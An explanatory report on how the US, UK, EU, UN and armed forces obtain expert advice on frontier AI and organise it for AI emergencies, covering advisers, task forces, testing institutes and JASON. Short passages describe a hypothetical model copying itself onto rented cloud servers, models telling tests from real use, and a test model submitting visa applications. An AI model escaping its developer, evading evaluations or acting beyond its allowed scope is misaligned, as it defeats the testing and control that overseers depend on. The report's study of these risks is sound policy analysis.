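# How governments use individual technical experts on advanced AI, and how to organise expert advice in an AI emergency

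## Why do governments depend on outside experts for advice on advanced AI?

Governments depend on outside experts for advice on advanced AI because they employ few specialists in it themselves. They have long taken outside advice on medicines, dams, reactors and weapons too, but in most of those fields they also employ a good number of specialists who can check it. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the people who understand those systems best work for the companies or for the universities and research groups that study them. Political and military leaders who have to make a decision about such a system must first find someone who understands it, then judge how far to trust that person.

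The most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time are usually called frontier AI. A small number of companies build them, and the leading developers in the United States are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that one system can do a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting text, making images and writing software. Governments initiated the report, a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

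### Where the knowledge sits

Governments built much of the earlier technology that they later had to govern. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work on nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But private companies have led AI since the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers call this "a public problem in private hands". By their figures, the United States houses about three-quarters of the world's computing power, and private firms own almost 94 per cent of that.

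The US government has its own AI experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier AI, had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025. Others work at the national laboratories, DARPA and the National Security Agency, though secrecy makes the last group hard to count. The frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security alone. CAISI, which by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to a November 2026 AP report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the same report.

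The gap in AI experience extends beyond specialist teams. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) found that private-sector job listings in the US were four times more likely to be AI-related than public-sector ones, and that public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. Officials who rarely use AI systems will struggle to judge the quality of a briefing about them.

Universities, non-profit groups and research centres also have expertise outside government. Universities have deep theoretical knowledge, but it is scattered, and academics seldom work to emergency deadlines. Non-profit groups such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, are small and specialised. Research centres such as RAND and MITRE already work for federal agencies and have many staff with security clearances. Nobody has a full count of the expertise outside government, and federal agencies often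 cannot tell what expertise other agencies have.

Companies also depend on governments, because they do not know what intelligence services know about hostile states or what weapons laboratories know about bombs. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, to find out whether its models pose nuclear risks. In October 2026 the company Scale published a test called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the test should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Very few people know both AI and a field such as virology well, so on many questions no single expert has the whole answer.

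AI companies do not always share what they know. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Egan and colleagues give the mild example of Google, which promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its systems could do. After launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. A regulator on a normal timetable can tolerate a month's delay.

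However, the companies do not have a complete answer either, and sometimes even the best-informed people do not yet know. New capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and even the people who train the models have a poor understanding of their inner workings. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer's own checks may miss a dangerous ability.

### How quickly an expert's knowledge dates

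The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that by the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Egan and colleagues, writing three months earlier, gave a figure of two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, up from five minutes for GPT-4 two and a half years before it. Both reports can be right, because the longer figure is for tasks that the system finishes about half the time, and "reliably" implies a higher success rate. A minister who saw both figures would need an expert to explain why they differ by a factor of four.

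Qualified people have also made poor forecasts about AI. In 2022 a group of domain experts and forecasters put the chance that an AI system would officially win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. A Google system did so in July 2025. Most virologists in one survey expected that no AI model would outperform a top virology team until after 2030. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of experts on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, and matched the best teams. Events with an 8.6 per cent chance happen about one time in twelve, so the Olympiad result alone does not discredit that forecast. Egan and colleagues also picked cases that suit their argument, and a written test is quite different from laboratory work. Still, both groups underestimated AI, and the virologists presumably knew their own field but misjudged the technology.

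An adviser's knowledge of how to design a fair test or what a regulator may lawfully order stays useful for years, but knowledge of what current models can do goes out of date within months. Someone who left a frontier AI company a year ago is therefore partly out of date on current models. Even the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts contributed to, includes only evidence from before December 2025, and developers have released several new generations of models since then.

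### Judging an expert one cannot check

Suppose two well-qualified people give a president opposite answers about whether a model is dangerous. The president could try to settle the question personally or try to work out which expert is more reliable. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes both options and finds the first extremely unpromising, because the experts' training puts them too far ahead. The president is then left with judging the experts, which is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

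The standard modern treatment of how laypeople can judge experts is *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001). It distinguishes real expertise, which is a large stock of true beliefs about a field plus the skill to apply them to new questions, from reputational expertise, which is being widely believed to have real expertise. A layperson sees only the reputation directly, so Goldman identifies five other kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

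Experts' arguments are of limited help, because the listener can't check most of the premises. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages to do the same, that is some sign that the first knows more. But quick, smooth answers also come from practice, and people who brief politicians for a living get plenty of it.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they regard as basic. AI changes quickly, so a doctorate from ten years ago shows agreement with the field as it stood then. Agreement among many experts is sometimes stronger evidence. But Goldman argues that once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second endorsement adds weight only if the second expert was more likely to endorse the claim if it was true than if it was false. A guru's disciples fail this condition,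 however many there are, because they would have repeated the guru's view whether or not it was true.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference could arise without anyone lying. A stake in an AI company deserves the same suspicion, as does a stake in the field being seen as important, though this is less obvious. Goldman points out that a whole research community can exaggerate its findings when it competes for money and attention, and that a layperson will have great trouble detecting this because the other experts they might ask share the bias.

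He thinks track record may be the best evidence. Few people in 2000 could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, a layperson can conclude, without learning astronomy, that the astronomer has some special means of knowing. This works poorly for frontier AI, because governments have faced few AI emergencies in which anyone could build up a record, and being right about the systems of 2022 is weak evidence that an expert will be right about systems that behave differently.

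Leaders also choose advisers for loyalty, which is not on Goldman's list. Loyalty is some evidence about an adviser's interests, because a loyal adviser is less likely to be secretly working for a company, a rival or a newspaper. It is not evidence that the adviser understands the model, and it may give the adviser a reason to soften bad news.

### Who advises, and on what

A personal adviser is an expert whose influence rests on a leader's trust and direct access rather than on an office with set procedures. Personal advisers can answer within the hour and be blunt in private. A chief scientific adviser holds an official post covering all of science, so their advice on AI often relays what specialists think. A standing advisory body has continuing members and rules, and a government can ask it for advice at any time. For example, Donald Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the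 US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In-house technical institutes such as AISI and CAISI employ people who test the systems themselves. A company briefer works for a developer and tells officials about that developer's own products. The briefer usually knows more than anyone else present, but also has more to lose.

People and offices can move between these categories. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber officials. That would bring the people who test models much closer to the people who make decisions about them. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and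 perhaps more money.

The value of technical knowledge also depends on what the adviser has to do. Establishing facts means saying what has happened, what a system can do and how sure anyone is. Setting out options means listing what the government could do next, with the likely consequences of each. Recommending means picking one. The *International AI Safety Report* keeps to the facts and makes no specific policy recommendations. A personal adviser may do all three in a five-minute conversation, and the leader may not notice when the adviser moves from facts to preferences. Technical knowledge matters most in establishing facts. A recommendation also depends on law, diplomacy and how much harm to accept for how much safety, and a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on those questions.

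### What an AI emergency changes

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and a government must decide within hours, days or weeks. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of a frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers before its developer has released it. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need, such as the power to order a shutdown.

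In a second case, an intelligence agency learns that a violent group has been using a powerful AI model to plan work on a pathogen. Some months earlier, the developer published the model's weights, the files that contain everything the model has learned. Nobody can recall them, because copies exist all over the world. The government must decide whether to warn laboratories and the public, which would also alert the group. To decide, it needs to know how much the model really helps. The agency knows about the group and the developer knows about the model, but neither can easily share its information with the other.

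Such cases have become less hypothetical during 2026 as reports of AI agents out of control have mounted, and more than one government is worried about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China needed "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

Routine AI policy is already hard, because governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. A ministry writing ordinary rules can publish a draft, hear from the companies and their critics, commission a study and correct itself later. In an emergency, most of these options are unavailable. Outside experts who could help may need clearances and contracts that usually take months. When the evidence is secret,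 officials can consult even fewer people, because they cannot share intelligence reports with experts who lack clearance.

A government should try to settle the technical questions in advance to some extent, but Mengesha and colleagues doubt that ranking risks by likelihood will help much. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years, and such rules can easily exclude novel AI risks. In a pilot study, the researchers rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI scenarios. Existing institutions could partly absorb biological and cyber cases, but in loss-of-control cases as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. The researchers rated each capability at most twice and treat the numbers as illustrative, so the result at most hints that governments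 would have least to fall back on in the cases where the expertise is most concentrated in companies.

In the case of the escaped model, the developer would have the logs, the weights and the engineers who know how the system behaves. It could also face lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a forced shutdown, depending on what the logs contain. Even honest staff might lean towards concluding that the problem is small. An independent expert could question that conclusion if the government had already found one and the company let that person see the evidence.

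## How do civilian governments choose and use advisers on frontier AI?

The US president has mostly chosen his own advisers on frontier AI, most of them investors, executives and lawyers. Britain's Prime Minister chose a senior figure at AISI, the institute that tests frontier models, as an adviser. The European Union and the United Nations each set up a panel of experts, with written rules for membership. None of these advisers can give orders to companies. The EU panel comes closest, because its alert can start an investigation that may lead to a model's withdrawal from the market.

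| Arrangement | Who appoints | On what criteria | Who sees the advice | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI "czar" | The president | None published | The president and his staff | Whatever the president decides |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | The president | Distinction outside the federal government | The president, and usually the public | Nothing directly |
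| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Mostly the office a member already holds | The president and his chief of staff | Action by agencies under existing law |
| CAISI (US) | The Commerce Department | Technical skill | Agencies and the developers it tests | Nothing directly |
| Prime Minister's AI Adviser (UK) | The Prime Minister | The Prime Minister's judgement | The Prime Minister | Whatever ministers decide |
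| AISI (UK) | The science department | Technical skill | Ministers, developers and partly the public | Nothing directly |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Expertise and independence from AI providers | The Commission's AI Office | A formal investigation of a model |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | Expertise, with a spread of regions | Everyone | Nothing directly |

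### David Sacks as a part-time adviser

In December 2024, shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had been an early executive at PayPal and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He knew how technology companies raise money and grow, but he had not worked as an AI researcher. His informal title, "czar", carried no legal powers and did not require a Senate vote, so he was a personal adviser to Trump.

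He was able to keep his position at Craft while he worked in the White House because he was a special government employee, a legal status for people who serve the federal government part-time or briefly. Congress created the status in 1962 so that agencies could use outside experts without making them give up their careers. These employees face looser limits on outside work and pay than full-time officials do.

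In return, the law limits their time. An office that appoints a special government employee must expect that person to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, which is about half the weekdays in a year. A day with any real work generally counts as a full day, which matters for someone whose job is mostly phone calls. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked Sacks to account for his days because they suspected he had exceeded the limit.

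Sacks left the post when his time as a special government employee ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. An adviser who has spent 125 of the 130 days allowed on ordinary policy has only five left when an emergency starts. The limit applies to a good-faith estimate of the days needed, so an agency that unexpectedly needs someone for longer does not break the law by keeping them past day 130. But no government should plan on that, and it would do better to keep some of an adviser's days in reserve.

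### The waivers

The main US conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for federal employees, including special government employees, to take part in a particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Such a matter can be a contract with one company or a rule for a whole industry, so someone with shares in chipmakers could break the law by working on a rule about chip exports.

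The official who appoints an employee can waive this ban. The employee must first disclose the stake in full, and the official must then find in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. Officials may consider, among other things, the size of the stake relative to the person's wealth.

The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, first for cryptocurrency and then for AI. In a March 2025 memorandum on cryptocurrency, the White House counsel recorded that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of holdings in digital assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks himself, and concluded that the remaining holdings were too small to matter. The AI waiver followed the same reasoning. Sacks had sold or agreed to sell some holdings, and he could keep the rest.

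Critics of Sacks thought he had kept far too many investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-related companies that his policies might help. Warren argued that he was leading a firm invested in cryptocurrency while guiding the country's policy on it, something the law would normally forbid. The White House replied that Sacks had addressed his potential conflicts and that his knowledge of the industry was valuable to the country. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict and said that government service had cost him money.

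The waivers were based on the size of Sacks's remaining stakes relative to his wealth, while the newspaper counted companies. A stake can be a small part of a fortune and still be worth millions of dollars. The count is also an imperfect measure, because many of the 449 were probably small stakes held through funds, and by 2025 almost any software company could claim some tie to AI. Neither the waivers nor the newspaper showed that the investments changed any particular piece of advice, and an outsider would be unlikely to find such proof.

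The sales also did not remove a professional stake. An investor who expects to return to investing in technology has reasons to stay on good terms with founders, whatever he has sold. But a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude most people who have recently worked in the industry. The waiver process at least produces a written record of the interests, which Congress and the press can debate and which would be useful to Goldman's layperson.

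### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's approach to AI. Five days earlier he had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. That same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had signed a voluntary agreement with him, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board.

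Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs from the reported charter:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

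Most people on the task force are there because of the office they hold. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the charter also lists two external participants, Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Trump had described what he wanted in an AI czar more loosely in September, writing "Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!", MeriTalk reported. A senior White House official later told the Wall Street Journal that the new role effectively made Clayton the czar, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

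The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. The charter, quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*, calls for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", in which companies steer their own regulator. It also calls for ways the government could respond better "under existing authorities", which suggests that the president wants measures that need no new law. But the task force may consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches.

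*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. If the 120 days run from then, the report is due in mid-February 2027. Clayton told CNBC the day after the meeting that the task force had set up three committees. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads critical infrastructure and Ferguson leads law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run the work on the accord. Any wrongdoing would go to the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department.

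Michael's committee probably matters most in an AI emergency, because it is to design a system for companies to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Without such a system, officials may learn of an event from the news and then spend hours finding the right engineer to call. Almost at once, the task force had to deal with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders told AI companies that week that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so the companies they were threatening did not yet have a new legal duty to notify anyone.

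On 3 December officials met the six companies again and agreed dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for stopping its models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes these as firm deadlines. The White House used softer wording for one step, saying the companies "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is non-binding and does not make clear what happens to a company that misses a date. The task force should still know, before its own report is due, whether the companies have met these dates.

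The same meeting touched on the purely technical question of whether recent discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects data and payments. Officials and companies, including those that had made the discoveries, repeated "the government's assessment" that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Neither CNA nor The News International reports which experts made that assessment or how sure they were. It may well be correct, but outsiders have little to judge it by.

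### How much the task force's leaders know about AI

None of the four leaders has a background in AI research, going by the careers described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton took an engineering degree in 1988 and became a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor. He also helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Ferguson has spent his career in law and government. Michael and Kupor both have law degrees and know the technology business well. Michael was chief business officer at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with more than $45 billion under management.

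This matters less than it may seem, because the chair has to get agencies to cooperate, notice when a question is still open and put choices to the president, and a lawyer who has run a financial regulator may do all of this better than a machine-learning researcher. Clayton has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed models of financial risk with the industry, work he has seen first-hand. But those regulators had the legal power to demand data, and they employed many economists and accountants who could check what the banks told them.

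The task force would therefore need technical people close to it. The government has employed such people before, including Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. He argued in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry can regulate itself effectively but that safety and public trust also require government involvement. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign that the White House was taking the subject seriously, but complained that nobody knew what authority the role would have, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models.

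### The president's science council and the law on advisory committees

At its first meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". PCAST is a standing advisory body of people from outside the federal government. Every president since Franklin Roosevelt has had a similar body, according to Fortune (2026).

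Trump's council can have up to 24 members, and he named the first 13 in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of AMD and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Kupor helped to build. Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's senior technology adviser. Members of such councils are usually special government employees too, but they meet only a few times a year, so the day limit rarely affects them.

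Clayton said that Sacks would lead the risk study. Sacks is an outside participant in the group that ordered the study and co-chairs the council that will write it. Several council members run or invest in the companies whose models the study will assess. They know a great deal about AI, and a report by people without their industry experience would have its own gaps. But most of them would lose money if the report led to strict rules, so any danger the council admits deserves more weight than its reassurances.

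Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 largely out of concern that industry groups were shaping policy in private meetings. The Act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee must have a charter and a federal official who attends its meetings. It must announce its meetings, usually at least 15 days ahead, open most of them to the public and release its papers. Its members' points of view must be "fairly balanced", although courts have often been reluctant to decide what balance means.

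A president can get advice in several ways without triggering the Act. The Act does not cover advice from one person, so Sacks could advise Trump privately while he was czar. It also does not cover groups made up wholly of federal officials. Everyone on the Super Intelligence Force is a federal official except Sacks and Rice. Critics said that industry lobbyists had acted as members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, but a federal appeals court held in 2005 that an outsider counts as a member only if he or she has a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. If Sacks and Rice only attend and speak, the Act probably does not apply to the Super Intelligence Force. The Act also exempts committees of the Director of National Intelligence when the director finds that national security prevents compliance, but this exemption might not cover a body that the president himself created.

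In an AI emergency, these rules make a single adviser or a group made up only of officials easier to use than a balanced committee. A committee may meet at shorter notice in exceptional circumstances and may close a meeting to discuss classified material, but its staff must know the procedures and have the paperwork ready. An official can avoid these procedures by phoning one trusted person, and the law does not require a public record of the call. The Act protects best against industry influence when there is time to follow its procedures, as there was for the PCAST study.

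### What CAISI contributes

CAISI supplies the test results that the task force and the science council otherwise lack. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff examine new models before release. It also tests foreign models, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones.

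The centre's findings trigger very little by themselves. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot delay a release or compel a company to hand over a model. Its advice reaches the president only if someone senior passes it on. The reported plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House would give that advice a more direct route, but could also leave the centre with fewer people to run the next tests.

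### Britain's combined post

Britain has tried to solve the problem of distance by making Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of AISI, the Prime Minister's AI Adviser in 2025 while keeping her at the institute. She had previously worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Her predecessor, Matt Clifford, had a background closer to Sacks's, having co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in start-ups. He wrote the government's plan for economic growth through AI before stepping down in the summer of 2025. The Prime Minister personally appoints the adviser, and a new Prime Minister can replace the adviser or leave the post empty.

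AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test frontier models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for ways around the models' safeguards. They send their results to developers and ministers, and publish some of the results. Like CAISI, AISI has no power to block a release, and it depends on companies agreeing to give it access to their models. But it is much larger than CAISI and has recruited many researchers from the frontier companies and leading universities.

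The overlap lets the adviser take test results straight to the Prime Minister. If she learns that a model has found a way around its safeguards, she can tell the Prime Minister the same day and explain how the test worked and what it might have missed. In an emergency, the Prime Minister would already know whom to call. Working with the testers every week should also keep the adviser's knowledge current, and she can turn to a staff of specialists, which Sacks did not have.

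The main risk is that the Prime Minister loses a second opinion. An adviser with some distance from AISI would be well placed to notice a flaw in its tests, but this adviser helped to run them. AISI staff who disagree with her may also struggle to reach ministers, because the normal route goes through her as their chief technology officer. She may have conflicting loyalties too, because AISI needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models, and the Prime Minister may need to hear something that would damage that goodwill.

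Her time at OpenAI is both an advantage and a possible source of bias. People who have worked inside a frontier company know how it makes decisions and which questions its staff would prefer to avoid. They may also share its assumptions, and so make the same mistakes as the company's own briefers. Britain has no direct equivalent of the American waiver memorandum. Civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department, but the government does not routinely publish every declaration. It was more open about Ian Hogarth, the technology investor it chose in 2023 to chair the taskforce that became AISI. It announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building the largest models.

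A fairly cheap remedy would be to keep the combined post and add a second person who can challenge whoever holds it. The government already has a Chief Scientific Adviser, whose office could ask an outside group to check AISI's most important findings. That would work only if the group could see the same evidence as AISI, much of which belongs to the AI companies.

### The EU's power to raise an alert

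The EU takes a more formal approach. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Members must have current expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. They publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

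The Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, or that a model belongs in the Act's strictest category, for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The alert must include reasons, a description of the facts and a contact at the company.

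The Commission can then inform the member states' representatives and open an assessment. It can demand documents from the company, test the model itself and appoint outside experts, including members of the panel. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, a year after the first duties on general-purpose models.

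No American or British adviser can start a legal process like this. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert. Officials who dislike the panel's conclusion can choose to do nothing, although they would then have a reasoned warning on file if something went wrong. The panel also has no automatic access to the models. It can ask the Commission to request information from a company, which takes time, and otherwise relies on what its members already know.

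The independence rule also has a drawback, because it excludes current employees of the frontier companies, who know the models best. It avoids the problem of Trump's science council but loses much of that council's knowledge. For an alert this is probably worthwhile, because an alert needs only grounds for suspicion and the Commission can get the details from the company afterwards. In an emergency lasting a few hours, the experts would still have to agree on a reasoned text before issuing an alert. A telephone warning from one member would be faster but would have no legal effect.

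### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so neither American nor Chinese experts can dominate the panel, even though companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

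The panel's main product is an annual report that summarises research on what AI can do and the risks it brings. The report should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, much like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments discuss the panel's report at a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. The panel cannot inspect a model, raise a formal alert or require a reply from any state.

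The panel could still be useful to governments with no AISI or CAISI of their own, which is most of them. A minister in a small country may have no national expert to call, and may first hear about a dangerous model from the company that sells it. The panel's reports would give that minister an independent account of the basic science and the names of 40 people who understand it, but the panel would have little to offer on a newly released model.

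## How do armed forces get technical advice on AI?

The US armed forces get technical advice on AI from academics, appointed boards, non-profit research centres, technology executives who serve as part-time officers, and the companies that sell them AI models. Britain relies more on scientists whom the government employs. Military advisers usually need security clearances, which most AI researchers do not have. Because armed forces also buy AI systems, their advisers on what a model can do may work for the company that sells it.

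### JASON

JASON is a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government since about 1960. Its founders were mostly physicists, and it now has about 70 members from a wider range of fields, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a contract listing from May 2026. Government agencies pay for studies of technical questions, and a few members work on each study, mostly during the summer, then write a report. Most of the reports are secret. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) describes what the group needs, including four meetings a year, a secure building and some of the government's highest security clearances.

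JASON chooses its own members, which is rare among government advisers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that this stops officials from skewing its studies by appointing political allies. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) called its members the world's most independent defence science advisers. However, a group that picks its own successors may keep picking people who think alike.

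Officials who can't change JASON's membership can still stop paying for it. DARPA ended its funding in 2002, after the group refused to admit three people the agency had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over as sponsor. In 2019 Mike Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, refused to renew his office's sponsorship. Defense News (2019) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed the end of the decades-old agreement but might still ask JASON for work. The National Nuclear Security Administration temporarily became the sponsor. The Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee, and the Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw both moves as part of a wider trend against independent technical advice.

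Congress intervened that December. Its *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019) says the defence secretary "shall seek to engage" JASON's members on an ongoing basis. Before ending the arrangement, the secretary must give Congress 180 days' notice and explain where else the Pentagon could get comparable advice. But the law does not require anyone to ask JASON a question. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON for the next fiscal year, and the House added $3 million to cover the group's overheads.

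JASON was still operating in 2026. HigherGov (2026) lists an order worth up to $7.0 million for MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the group's meetings and security, from March 2026 to February 2027. The order came from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had dropped JASON in 2019. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, now runs that office. MITRE's main contract was due to expire in August 2026, and in May the Pentagon started looking for an organisation to do the work after that. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres, because it wanted unbiased research.

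JASON studied AI for the Pentagon in a January 2017 report, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised. The group thought that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals, was still a long way off. According to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, it also thought the subject got more attention than its size or success deserved. That judgement looks poor in hindsight, although people still disagree about whether today's systems count as general intelligence.

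JASON's warning about reliability has lasted better. It wrote that AI researchers had not systematically worked on whether their systems were reliable, easy to maintain or resistant to attack, and that it was unclear whether engineers could verify such systems with their usual methods. It said the workings of neural networks were "almost unknowably intricate", so they could fail in ways that people would not anticipate. The group called this a potential roadblock to the Pentagon's use of AI, especially in lethal weapons. Nine years later, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over much the same issue.

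### The Pentagon's advisory boards

The defence secretary appoints the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards. Until 2026, two of these boards dealt with technology. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, answered complex scientific and technical questions. The Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its first chairman, brought in people from the technology industry to improve how the Pentagon works.

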